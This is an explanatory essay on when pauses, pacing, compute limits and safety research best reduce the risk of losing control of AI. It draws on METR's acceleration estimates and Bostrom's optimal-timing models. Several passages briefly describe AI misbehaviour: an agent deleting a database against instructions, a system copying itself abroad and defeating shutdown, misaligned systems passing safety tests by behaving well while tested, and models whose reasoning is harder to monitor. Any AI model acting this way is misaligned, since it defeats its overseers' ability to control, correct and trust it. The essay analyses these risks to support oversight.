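# How the timing of AI regulation, safety research and compute limits affects the risk of losing control

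## Loss of control, computing power and AI that builds AI

AI governance is the study and practice of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence. One of its central worries is that developers could build AI systems that nobody can correct or switch off. The proposed countermeasures fall into three groups. Safety research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their operators intend, and to detect when they don't. Regulation puts legal duties on the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") systems, such as testing a model before release, reporting incidents, or stopping development at a certain level of capability. Compute limits restrict computing power ("compute") by limiting the chips a developer may buy or the number of operations it may use to train one model.

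How much regulation, safety research or compute limits help depends on when they take effect. A monitoring method may help a lot before a company hands its research over to AI systems, but very little afterwards. A two-year halt may come before researchers have anything dangerous to study. Comparing such cases requires knowing fairly precisely what losing control means, what drives AI progress, and how much of the work of building their successors AI systems have already taken over.

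### What counts as losing control

Loss of control has no agreed definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found several disagreements. Some definitions cover only superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some refer to control and others to oversight. They also differ on whether people could ever regain control.

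Whether an incident counts as a loss of control can depend on how the term is defined. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes a customer database it was told to leave alone, and the engineers restore the data from a backup that afternoon. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts an AI system that deviates from its operators' rules, so, read literally, it would class this as a loss of control. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, would not, because its definition covers only AI outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Both definitions would cover an AI system that copied itself onto servers in several countries, earned the money to pay for them, and defeated every attempt to shut it down.

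Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). In their terms, the deleted database is a Deviation. The self-copying system is Bounded loss of control if governments can still contain it, even at great cost. They reserve Strict loss of control for events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. These categories don't clearly cover a case in which everyone is alive and perhaps comfortable but nobody can change what the AI systems do. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their scope because it is so uncertain. A discussion of timing should include it, so a broader definition is better here: loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that matter, or steer how new ones are built.

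The disagreement about whether control could be recovered affects when countermeasures are useful. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, describes loss of control as having no clear way back. If that is right, countermeasures would help only before control is lost. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, so countermeasures could still have some value afterwards.

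Stix and colleagues distinguish a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could get enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, from the catalyst that triggers the loss. The catalyst might be misalignment (the system pursues goals its developers did not intend) or an ordinary malfunction. A society could remain vulnerable for a week or for ten years before anything happened, so when harm appears is a poor guide to when protections had to be in place.

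### What drives AI progress

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) attribute AI progress to more compute and better software. Compute grows when companies spend more on it or when engineers design chips that deliver more for the same money. OpenAI's GPT-3, which could hold a conversation and write working code, was largely a scaled-up version of GPT-2, which mostly produced nonsense. Software here means nearly everything apart from the hardware, including the model's structure, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished system. Better software comes from research labour, and researchers also need compute to run experiments.

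The three inputs to track are compute, research labour and software efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets out of each unit of compute. Software efficiency builds up over time because discoveries remain available once made, and it can rise quickly. OpenAI found that image-recognition systems in 2017 needed one eighteenth of the compute needed in 2012 for the same performance, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

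Forecasters often fold compute and software into one number, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, defines this growth more carefully. It is the factor by which a team starting with the older model and its algorithms would have had to scale up its compute to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt to the larger machine.

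Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a limit on one leaves the other free to grow. If a treaty froze the compute a developer may use for training while software efficiency kept tripling every year (an illustrative figure), the largest legal model would have nine times as much effective compute after two years. Eth and Davidson raise the same problem for existing proposals, most of which regulate hardware. They argue that rapid software progress would soon make the proposed thresholds out of date. A freeze that also covered experiments would slow software progress, though people disagree about how much.

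### The self-improvement loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion". In current usage, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts, and an intelligence explosion is a very fast takeoff.

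Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into links, and each of them can be weak:

- More capable AI supplies more research labour. How much more depends on whether the new abilities are ones that research needs.
- More labour adds to total research effort, unless compute runs short. A thousand excellent researchers queueing for the same chips may get little more done than a hundred.
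- More effort produces more capable AI, but with diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier discoveries.

Whether the loop speeds up by itself or fades depends on the combined strength of all three, which economists can express as a mathematical threshold. Eth and Davidson judged it plausible that software progress alone crosses this threshold, so that the first systems able to automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months on the same hardware. They expected the shortage of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model to slow this down, though past efficiency gains have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs and might continue to do so.

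Public discussion tends to confuse three stages of AI-driven research. The mildest is assistance, in which AI writes code, monitors training runs and drafts analyses while people decide what to do. The next is measurable speed-up, in which a company's models improve faster than they would have without AI's help. The last is full automation, in which AI does the research alone and removing the human researchers would not slow it down.

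Reaching one stage in the automation of AI research does not guarantee reaching the next. A company can let AI write nearly all its code and see no speed-up if progress is limited by compute or by the judgement of a few senior people. The pace could double while people still make every important decision. Full automation doesn't have to lead to an intelligence explosion either. Davidson expects it to make AI progress two to three times faster even without one, and he thinks society couldn't handle even that.

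### The evidence in late 2026

AI assistance with research is now well established. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

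The company's November figures were more uneven. Although agents sometimes complete several days' work, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this kind of ability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It stood at about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months. At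 the current rate, delaying a rule by a year means facing systems with a horizon about ten times as long, compared with three to four times at the earlier rate.

METR's own results give some reason for caution about how far this carries over to real research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, supports the same caution. It found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train on it directly.

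Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with the length of task that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about a year and a half of progress, so the gap alone would delay the forecasts without overturning them. A more serious objection is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

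The most detailed evidence of measurable speed-up comes from a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR staff spent over eleven weeks there, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main measurement, on an index that pools many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that faster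 growth in training compute does not explain it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year.

Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some other evidence does support it. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards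 Potential RSI in 2027*.

Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* at the end of November that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in both the quality of its Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. He did not claim that the loop runs on its own. Faisal describes the practice as AI helping researchers to design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models, which by itself is assistance. Google released four Gemini 4 variants between October 13 and November 18, but frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster improvement. The 41-fold gap that Naam found for Google is also a reason not to read too much into Kavukcuoglu's remark.

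Nobody reports having fully automated AI research, so there are only forecasts of that stage. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI research. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

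Forecasts like these have moved in both directions. METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect full automation sooner. Less than a year earlier, AI Futures (2025), the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, had moved its forecast for the Automated Coder (AI that fully automates software engineering) about three to five years later than in its previous model. Todd's extrapolation also rests on data from one company and may not hold for others. Davidson accepts that the Anthropic findings bring full automation closer, but he takes them as only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards, because a doubling of speed without a compute shortage doesn't rule out a shortage later. He calls himself less bullish than AI Futures seems to be.

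### Four variables of timing

An intervention's start date is the day it takes effect. Its capability level at the start is what frontier systems can do on that day, measured by time horizon, effective compute or some other metric. The capability level has to be stated separately because the pace of progress is so uncertain. When a law takes effect in January 2028, AI might still need constant supervision, or it might have been running its own research for months. Legislators can fix either the date or the capability level at which a rule takes effect, but they have to accept uncertainty about the other.

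Duration, or how long the measure lasts, means different things for a pause, which stops frontier capability from rising, and for pacing, which only slows the rise. Pacing has support inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, and its signatories include people from several of the leading companies.

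The response lag is the time between a danger arising and a countermeasure taking effect. It includes noticing the danger, agreeing that it is real, deciding what to do and doing it. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research gives an idea of how long the first steps can take. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review was published on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. The wait for this outside opinion, which is only part of the response lag, was about as long as the time horizon currently takes to double.

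## At what point in the rise of capability a delay reduces risk most

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, defines the critical window as the range of capability in which an extra month of preparation reduces risk most, just below the level at which systems become seriously dangerous. Suppose a government could delay AI development only once, for six months. If it acted before this window, safety researchers would spend the six months on systems quite unlike the dangerous ones, and if it waited until after the window, the dangerous systems would already be running.

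Preparation for misaligned AI is most productive when AI systems are near the dangerous level, because researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the ones they fear, or deliberately train models to have the suspected fault. Systems near that level can also help with research more than any earlier ones could. The most productive period for preparation differs for other risks. For mass unemployment, Calero suggests that it may begin as the first job losses appear, when political support for preparing is strongest.

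The range of capability in which a delay reduces risk most probably has no clear boundaries, and people may not know when they are in it. A long delay there also gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model and lets more developers reach the same level, so without useful work it could raise the overall risk.

### What a pause does to the window

In a hypothetical example where capability doubles every 6 months and the window spans three doublings, the window lasts 18 months if nobody intervenes.

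| Intervention | Months in the window | Months by which the dangerous level arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| 6-month pause before the window | 18 | 6 |
| 6-month pause before the window, then double speed through half of it | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 6-month pause halfway through the window, then double speed | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Half speed throughout the window | 36 | 18 |

A six-month pause before the window delays the dangerous level by six months, but researchers still get 18 months with the most informative systems. People can use the extra months to pass laws or do theoretical work, but those months are less useful than extra months inside the window.

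The double speed in the third row comes from an overhang, the unused potential in hardware and algorithms that builds up during a restriction. If a government forbids large training runs for six months, engineers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. A training run of a given size gets cheaper, and each unit of compute yields more capability. When the ban ends, developers can use these improvements all at once, and the prospect of larger gains attracts more investment. Calero expects capability to climb faster than it would have without the ban, though not quite back to its old path. In the example, half of the window takes 4.5 months instead of 9, so the whole window shrinks to 13.5 months.

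The early pause has then added six months before the window and removed 4.5 months inside it, so it has done harm if a month before the window is worth less than three quarters as much as a month inside it.

Pausing halfway through the window works better, but the same catch-up afterwards leaves a gain of only 1.5 months. Halving the speed throughout doubles the window to 36 months. That comparison makes pacing look better than it is, because the restriction has to hold for three years instead of six months. Pacing also creates an overhang, and the example puts the catch-up after the window, where it no longer reduces preparation time. Calero's version of this argument assumes that preparation has succeeded by then. If it hasn't, developers move quickly through the most dangerous range of capability during the catch-up.

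The size of an overhang depends on how long and how strict the restriction is. Its effect on the window also depends on how much time passes between the end of the restriction and the opening of the window, because a long gap lets the overhang run out first. Very long restrictions might create less overhang per year. Chipmakers improve largely by producing at scale, so a five-year limit that reduced demand for chips would slow hardware progress too. Calero doesn't claim to be confident about any of this, since it depends on how chipmakers and cloud companies would respond.

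Calero prefers pacing that begins before the window, continues through it, and gets stricter or looser as evidence comes in. Researchers may learn all they can from systems at one level of capability and then need slightly more capable ones, which they wouldn't get under a full pause. Calero thinks a full pause could still be right if danger appears abruptly at a level of capability that no warning sign reveals in advance, if being close to the danger doesn't make preparation much more productive, or if preparation takes so long that only a complete stop provides the time. Poor warning signs are a real possibility, since METR could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

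The window could be much shorter than 18 months. If it spanned three doublings of METR's time horizon, at the current rate of 3.6 months per doubling, it would last less than 11 months. A review that took as long as METR's review of Anthropic would use up a third of that time.

### The six-month pause proposed in 2023

The best-known proposal for a delay came in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced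 AI* (2023) reported more than 30,000 by September, but the pause never happened.

The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the letter, acknowledged in its FAQ that the work would take longer than six months, and argued that the proposal could help create the political will for it. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited the precedent of biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA over safety fears before their 1975 conference at Asilomar.

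Calero objects that the six-month pause would have gained time in 2023 but none in the critical window, when people would know much more about the risks. Later events fit this objection, since more than three years passed before METR found that AI was measurably speeding up a developer's research. If the window lies near that point, any overhang from the pause would have had years to disappear. The pause would probably have delayed the window by a few months at most, without noticeably changing its length.

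The proposal also left most research alone, since laboratories would have stopped only their largest training runs and continued to improve algorithms on smaller ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considered a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, while other research continues. The AI Futures Project's model gave a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate concerns a single run, so it doesn't carry over directly to an industry-wide halt, but it suggests that a rule about training runs can delay capability by much less than its stated length.

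The blog Planned Obsolescence raised a different worry within days of the letter. Perhaps only OpenAI could have trained a model larger than GPT-4 in the following six months, so the pause might have restricted only OpenAI while its rivals caught up. OpenAI might then have trained an even larger model than planned to regain its lead. A commenter on the post relayed a related argument from Matthew Barnett, who opposed the pause. Barnett thought progress was gradual partly because no company could suddenly make its training runs a million times larger. Hardware could keep improving unused during a long ban, and if a war then suddenly ended the ban, companies could make such a jump.

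A later letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a moratorium on superintelligence, and the AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The letter tied the moratorium to a level of capability instead of a period of months, which avoids the problem of a pause expiring before AI reaches the point where a delay reduces risk most.

### When waiting pays

Even a pause that works perfectly postpones whatever good advanced AI would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to weigh this delay against the reduction in risk. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Patients can wait for surgeons to improve, but some will die before then. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

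Earlier models were mostly about what was best for humanity as a whole. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. Binder's 2021 model compares the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence with background dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that the superintelligence might remove. In that model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than the background danger accumulates. Jones (2024) asked how long a society should run AI that boosts economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depended heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

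Bostrom's new models count only people who are alive now. In the simplest one, people launch superintelligence either at once or never. They have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 if the launch succeeds, which is the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, that threshold would be 33%.

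A more useful version lets risk fall while people wait. It needs four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, set at 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400.
- p is the chance that launching now would kill everyone.
- s is the rate at which safety work reduces p. It is a continuous rate, so s = 0.2 means that risk falls by about 18% a year.

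Consider a short postponement. Safety work lowers the risk at the rate s × p. Meanwhile people die at the rate m₀, and each loses a long future that they would have had with probability 1 − p. Waiting pays while

s × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The small term m₁ accounts for the life that people enjoy while they wait. Solving for p shows that waiting pays until risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

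The formula for life expectancy in Bostrom's appendix leads to the same threshold. If risk starts at p₀ and p₀ is above p*, the best wait is

wait = (1/s) × ln(p₀ / p*)

If p₀ is already at or below p*, the best wait is zero. The results for an initial risk of 50% are as follows.

| s | Fall in risk per year | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2.4% | 3.0 years |
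| 0.2 | 18% | 10.8% | 7.7 years |
| 0.08 | 8% | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 0.02 | 2% | 54% | None |

The longest worthwhile waits, of nearly ten years, occur when safety progress is moderate. When progress is fast (s = 1), it is worth waiting until the risk is much lower, but that takes only three years. Waiting achieves too little if progress is slow. At s = 0.02, the first year would cut the 50% risk by about one percentage point. In the same year 2.5% of people would die, half of whom would otherwise have lived to benefit, and that loss would outweigh the reduction in risk.

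Waiting can bring large gains even on these terms. At s = 0.2, waiting 7.7 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 1,040, although about one person in six dies before the launch.

Bostrom then adds complications, which change the best wait much more when safety research is slow. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, the basic model favours an immediate launch. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops back to zero, and adding a realistic dislike of gambling with one's life raises it to 4.4 years. If the risk instead falls by 50% a year, the same changes only move the best wait between 3.2 and 3.9 years. The model is therefore of almost no use for choosing a launch date if safety research is slow.

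The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Giving their interests extra weight, as some theories of justice require, makes the best delay even shorter.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's later models drop the assumption that safety work proceeds at a constant rate. They divide the time before launch into two phases, separated by the moment at which developers could first deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Before that moment, researchers can study only precursors. Afterwards, they can examine the actual system, test it under restrictions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of rapid progress that fades as researchers solve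 the easier problems. (Whether safety research really does speed up late is a separate question with its own evidence.)

In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the following year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. Risk therefore nearly halves in the first 1.3 years. At the 5% rate, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter over the next five years.

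A short pause after AGI is therefore often best. If AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause lasts about nine months for an initial risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50%, and five years for 95%. If the initial risk is 1%, no pause is justified in any of the eight scenarios.

Many of the optimal pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when the assumed bursts of progress end. Bostrom chose those durations to illustrate the idea, so the model can't show whether a real pause should last one year or four. It does support pausing as soon as the real system exists, provided that a burst of progress really occurs then.

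If people can also speed up the first phase, hurrying is often worthwhile because the benefits arrive sooner. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than by default. At an initial risk of 80%, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2. Bostrom sums up the general approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he adds that the models alone don't support any particular policy.

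With safety tests, the best date is no longer fixed but depends on the test results. In the version of the model with tests, people begin Phase 2 without knowing the risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 99% or any of five values in between. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times in five. These tests can identify very dangerous systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

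Even such weak tests are useful, because people can launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. In the scenario with AGI available today and slow later progress, the expected pause is 1.4 years for the safest kind of system and 8.9 years for the most dangerous. Compared with a fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait by about 14 months and reduces average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When later progress is faster, testing shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

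### Whose survival counts

The most important assumption in these models is that only existing people count. While they wait, they die at the ordinary rate, about 2.5% a year. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would instead use the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which is far lower. If that chance were 0.1%, an illustrative figure, and the initial risk were 50%, the best wait would rise from 3 years in Bostrom's model to about 6 at s = 1, and from 7.7 years to 23 at s = 0.2. At s = 0.02, where safety progress is slowest, it would rise from nothing, meaning an immediate launch, to about 118 years.

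Much of the criticism posted under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong concerned this point. Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years leaves out ordinary people's wishes that their children also have happy lives and that the world not end. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

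Bostrom replied that the existing-people view is only one component of his overall position, and that it is useful to work out what each component implies. He also argued that voters and governments put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now. He answered Kulveit's point about family by saying that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for parents favours an earlier one. This answers the worry about relatives but doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom left the analysis of extinction risk for future work.

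Even a modest concern for later generations can lengthen the best wait before launch. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those who come after them. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. By the model's formulas, this cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and people would still expect to live for about a thousand years. The same commenter found a misprint in Bostrom's results. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not 14.3.

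That commenter also asked whether the pause would ever end, since the people alive each year would have their own reasons to wait three more years. In the basic model it would end, because the rule is to launch once risk falls to p*, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to p* and shortens the remaining wait. Bostrom worries that in practice the launch could be postponed endlessly, because the people who decide on the date may keep finding it inconvenient to launch that year.

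Some critics asked why people shouldn't pursue longer lives by other means before building AGI. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or brain preservation would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if AGI were available today, with an initial risk of 80% and slow later progress, the best pause would be 6.3 years at normal death rates, but 18 years if medicine had already reduced the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds. However, he expects near-AGI systems to raise death rates sooner than they lower them, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce, since new medicines need years of trials.

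The risk in these models, p, is also narrower than the risk of losing control, because it is the probability that everyone dies, or more generally the fraction of people who die. A launch that left everyone alive but powerless would count as a success if people lived long lives afterwards. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and concludes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than his figures. Someone who thinks permanent powerlessness is nearly as bad as death would conclude instead that the relevant risk is higher than the risk of extinction.

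### Whether anyone can stop at the last moment

"Swift to harbor, slow to berth" works only if developers slow down at the end. Bostrom finds it most attractive for the leading developer to pause by using up its own lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, while many of his optimal pauses last 1.3 years. A longer pause would need rivals to stop as well, or governments to make them stop.

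Bostrom worries that a badly designed government moratorium could drive work underground or into the military, or become permanent. A pause that comes too early might also persuade people that pausing is pointless, so they refuse to do it when it matters. But this is a guess about politics, and people who had never practised a pause might be worse prepared to carry one out.

Bostrom's rates of progress allow a rough comparison between an early delay and a late pause. Five extra years of safety work before AGI, at 5% a year, would cut risk by about 23%. A pause of 1.3 years after AGI would cut it by about 48%. If the early delay were certain, the late pause would reduce expected risk more only if it had at least about an even chance of happening. The comparison leaves out the people who would die during the longer delay. It also treats the two as alternatives, although doing both would cut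 risk by about 60%.

Risk may also not fall as predictably as Bostrom's models assume. In them, risk depends on how long people have worked on safety and on whether AGI exists yet, and it never rises. In reality, a new training method could undo earlier progress. Safety tests would detect some of these setbacks, but only if dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones. A misaligned system that behaved well during tests would pass them, and each pass would bring the launch closer.

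### The case for slowing down now

A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence favoured slowing down immediately and slowing down even more later. GPT-4 and its contemporaries were the first models useful for experiments on deception and other misbehaviour, and the post argued that this research could make a lot of progress in five years. It expected humanity to do much better with twenty years to prepare than with five. Ideally, it said, developers would repeatedly make models slightly bigger and then pause to test them. But it considered the most important pause to be the one just before a model capable of making humans obsolete, and thought earlier pauses were mostly valuable as preparation for that one. It therefore agreed with Bostrom that time is worth more at that late stage, but disagreed with him about hurrying to reach it.

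Lifland of the AI Futures Project goes further, arguing that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries could then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The aim is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

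The argument depends mainly on how long preparation will take. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an agreement. In the post Lifland was responding to, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he expects the technology to bring great benefits. He also believes that developers can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

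If Lifland is right about the years required, a pause of 1.3 years at the end would be far too short. His proposal also differs from the 2023 letter in ways that answer some of Calero's objections. It would stop research as well as large training runs, so algorithms would improve much more slowly during the pause and the overhang would consist mostly of better hardware. It also comes when AI is much more capable than it was in 2023. If the critical window starts when AI measurably speeds up its own development, a pause now would fall inside it.

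The main risk of pausing immediately is that the negotiations fail. American developers would then resume with better chips and a smaller lead, and competitive pressure would make it hard for them to go slowly. Whether the attempt is worth that risk depends on the chance of an agreement, which Lifland does not estimate. Pausing immediately looks better than saving the American lead for a shorter pause later if preparation needs many years and an agreement is achievable, and worse if both are doubtful.

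Nobody knows exactly where the window begins, so any slowdown is likely to start too early or too late. In the example with 6-month doublings, suppose developers halve their speed one doubling before the window opens. They lose six months of progress, but researchers still get the full 36 months inside the window. If developers start one doubling after it opens, researchers get only 30. Both starts are mistimed by six months, but the late one loses time when preparation is most productive. This is a reason to start the slowdown somewhat early, provided it continues through the window. The same reasoning doesn't support a short early pause, because the pause could end before the window opens.

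## Whether safety research is worth more early or late

The argument for slowing down inside the critical window assumes that a month of safety research achieves more when dangerous systems are close to being built. This is true of much research, but some projects need to start years ahead, because each step depends on the last or because the people who could do the work haven't yet entered the field.

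Safety research is parallel when extra people can finish it sooner. For example, ten teams can look for ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model at the same time. Research is sequential when each step needs the result of the previous one. A team might invent a training method, train a model with it, study how the model fails, and then revise the method. Nine more teams could try nine other methods, which would make it more likely that one works, but they wouldn't help any team get through its own steps faster.

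### Reasons to start early

The philosopher Toby Ord called this problem serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). Deep research on a new danger might need a long series of stages, each finished before the next can start, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was less certain of this argument than of his others, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most. The median expert in a survey he cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so a two-year lead time was no reason to hurry in 2014. But if AI is running its own research by the end of 2027, as Todd projects, a project that needs two years is already late.

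Ord also argued that early work can make a field grow. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of research later, because recruits bring in further recruits until the field runs out of people who are easy to interest. But a field that grows by, say, 30% a year takes more than two and a half years to double, so recruiting does the most good when the danger is still far away.

Early results can also change which systems companies build. Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If researchers worked out which design choices cause these changes, the finding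 would be most valuable before companies had built several generations of models around those choices. Ord calls such work course setting, and it achieves more the earlier it is done.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added an argument that depends on nobody knowing the deadline. If advanced AI arrives late, many people will have worked on safety by then, and a year of work done now will have added little. If it arrives soon, few people will have had the chance, so the same year of work counts for more. He compared research aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with research aimed at its arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"):

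value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = P × N × R

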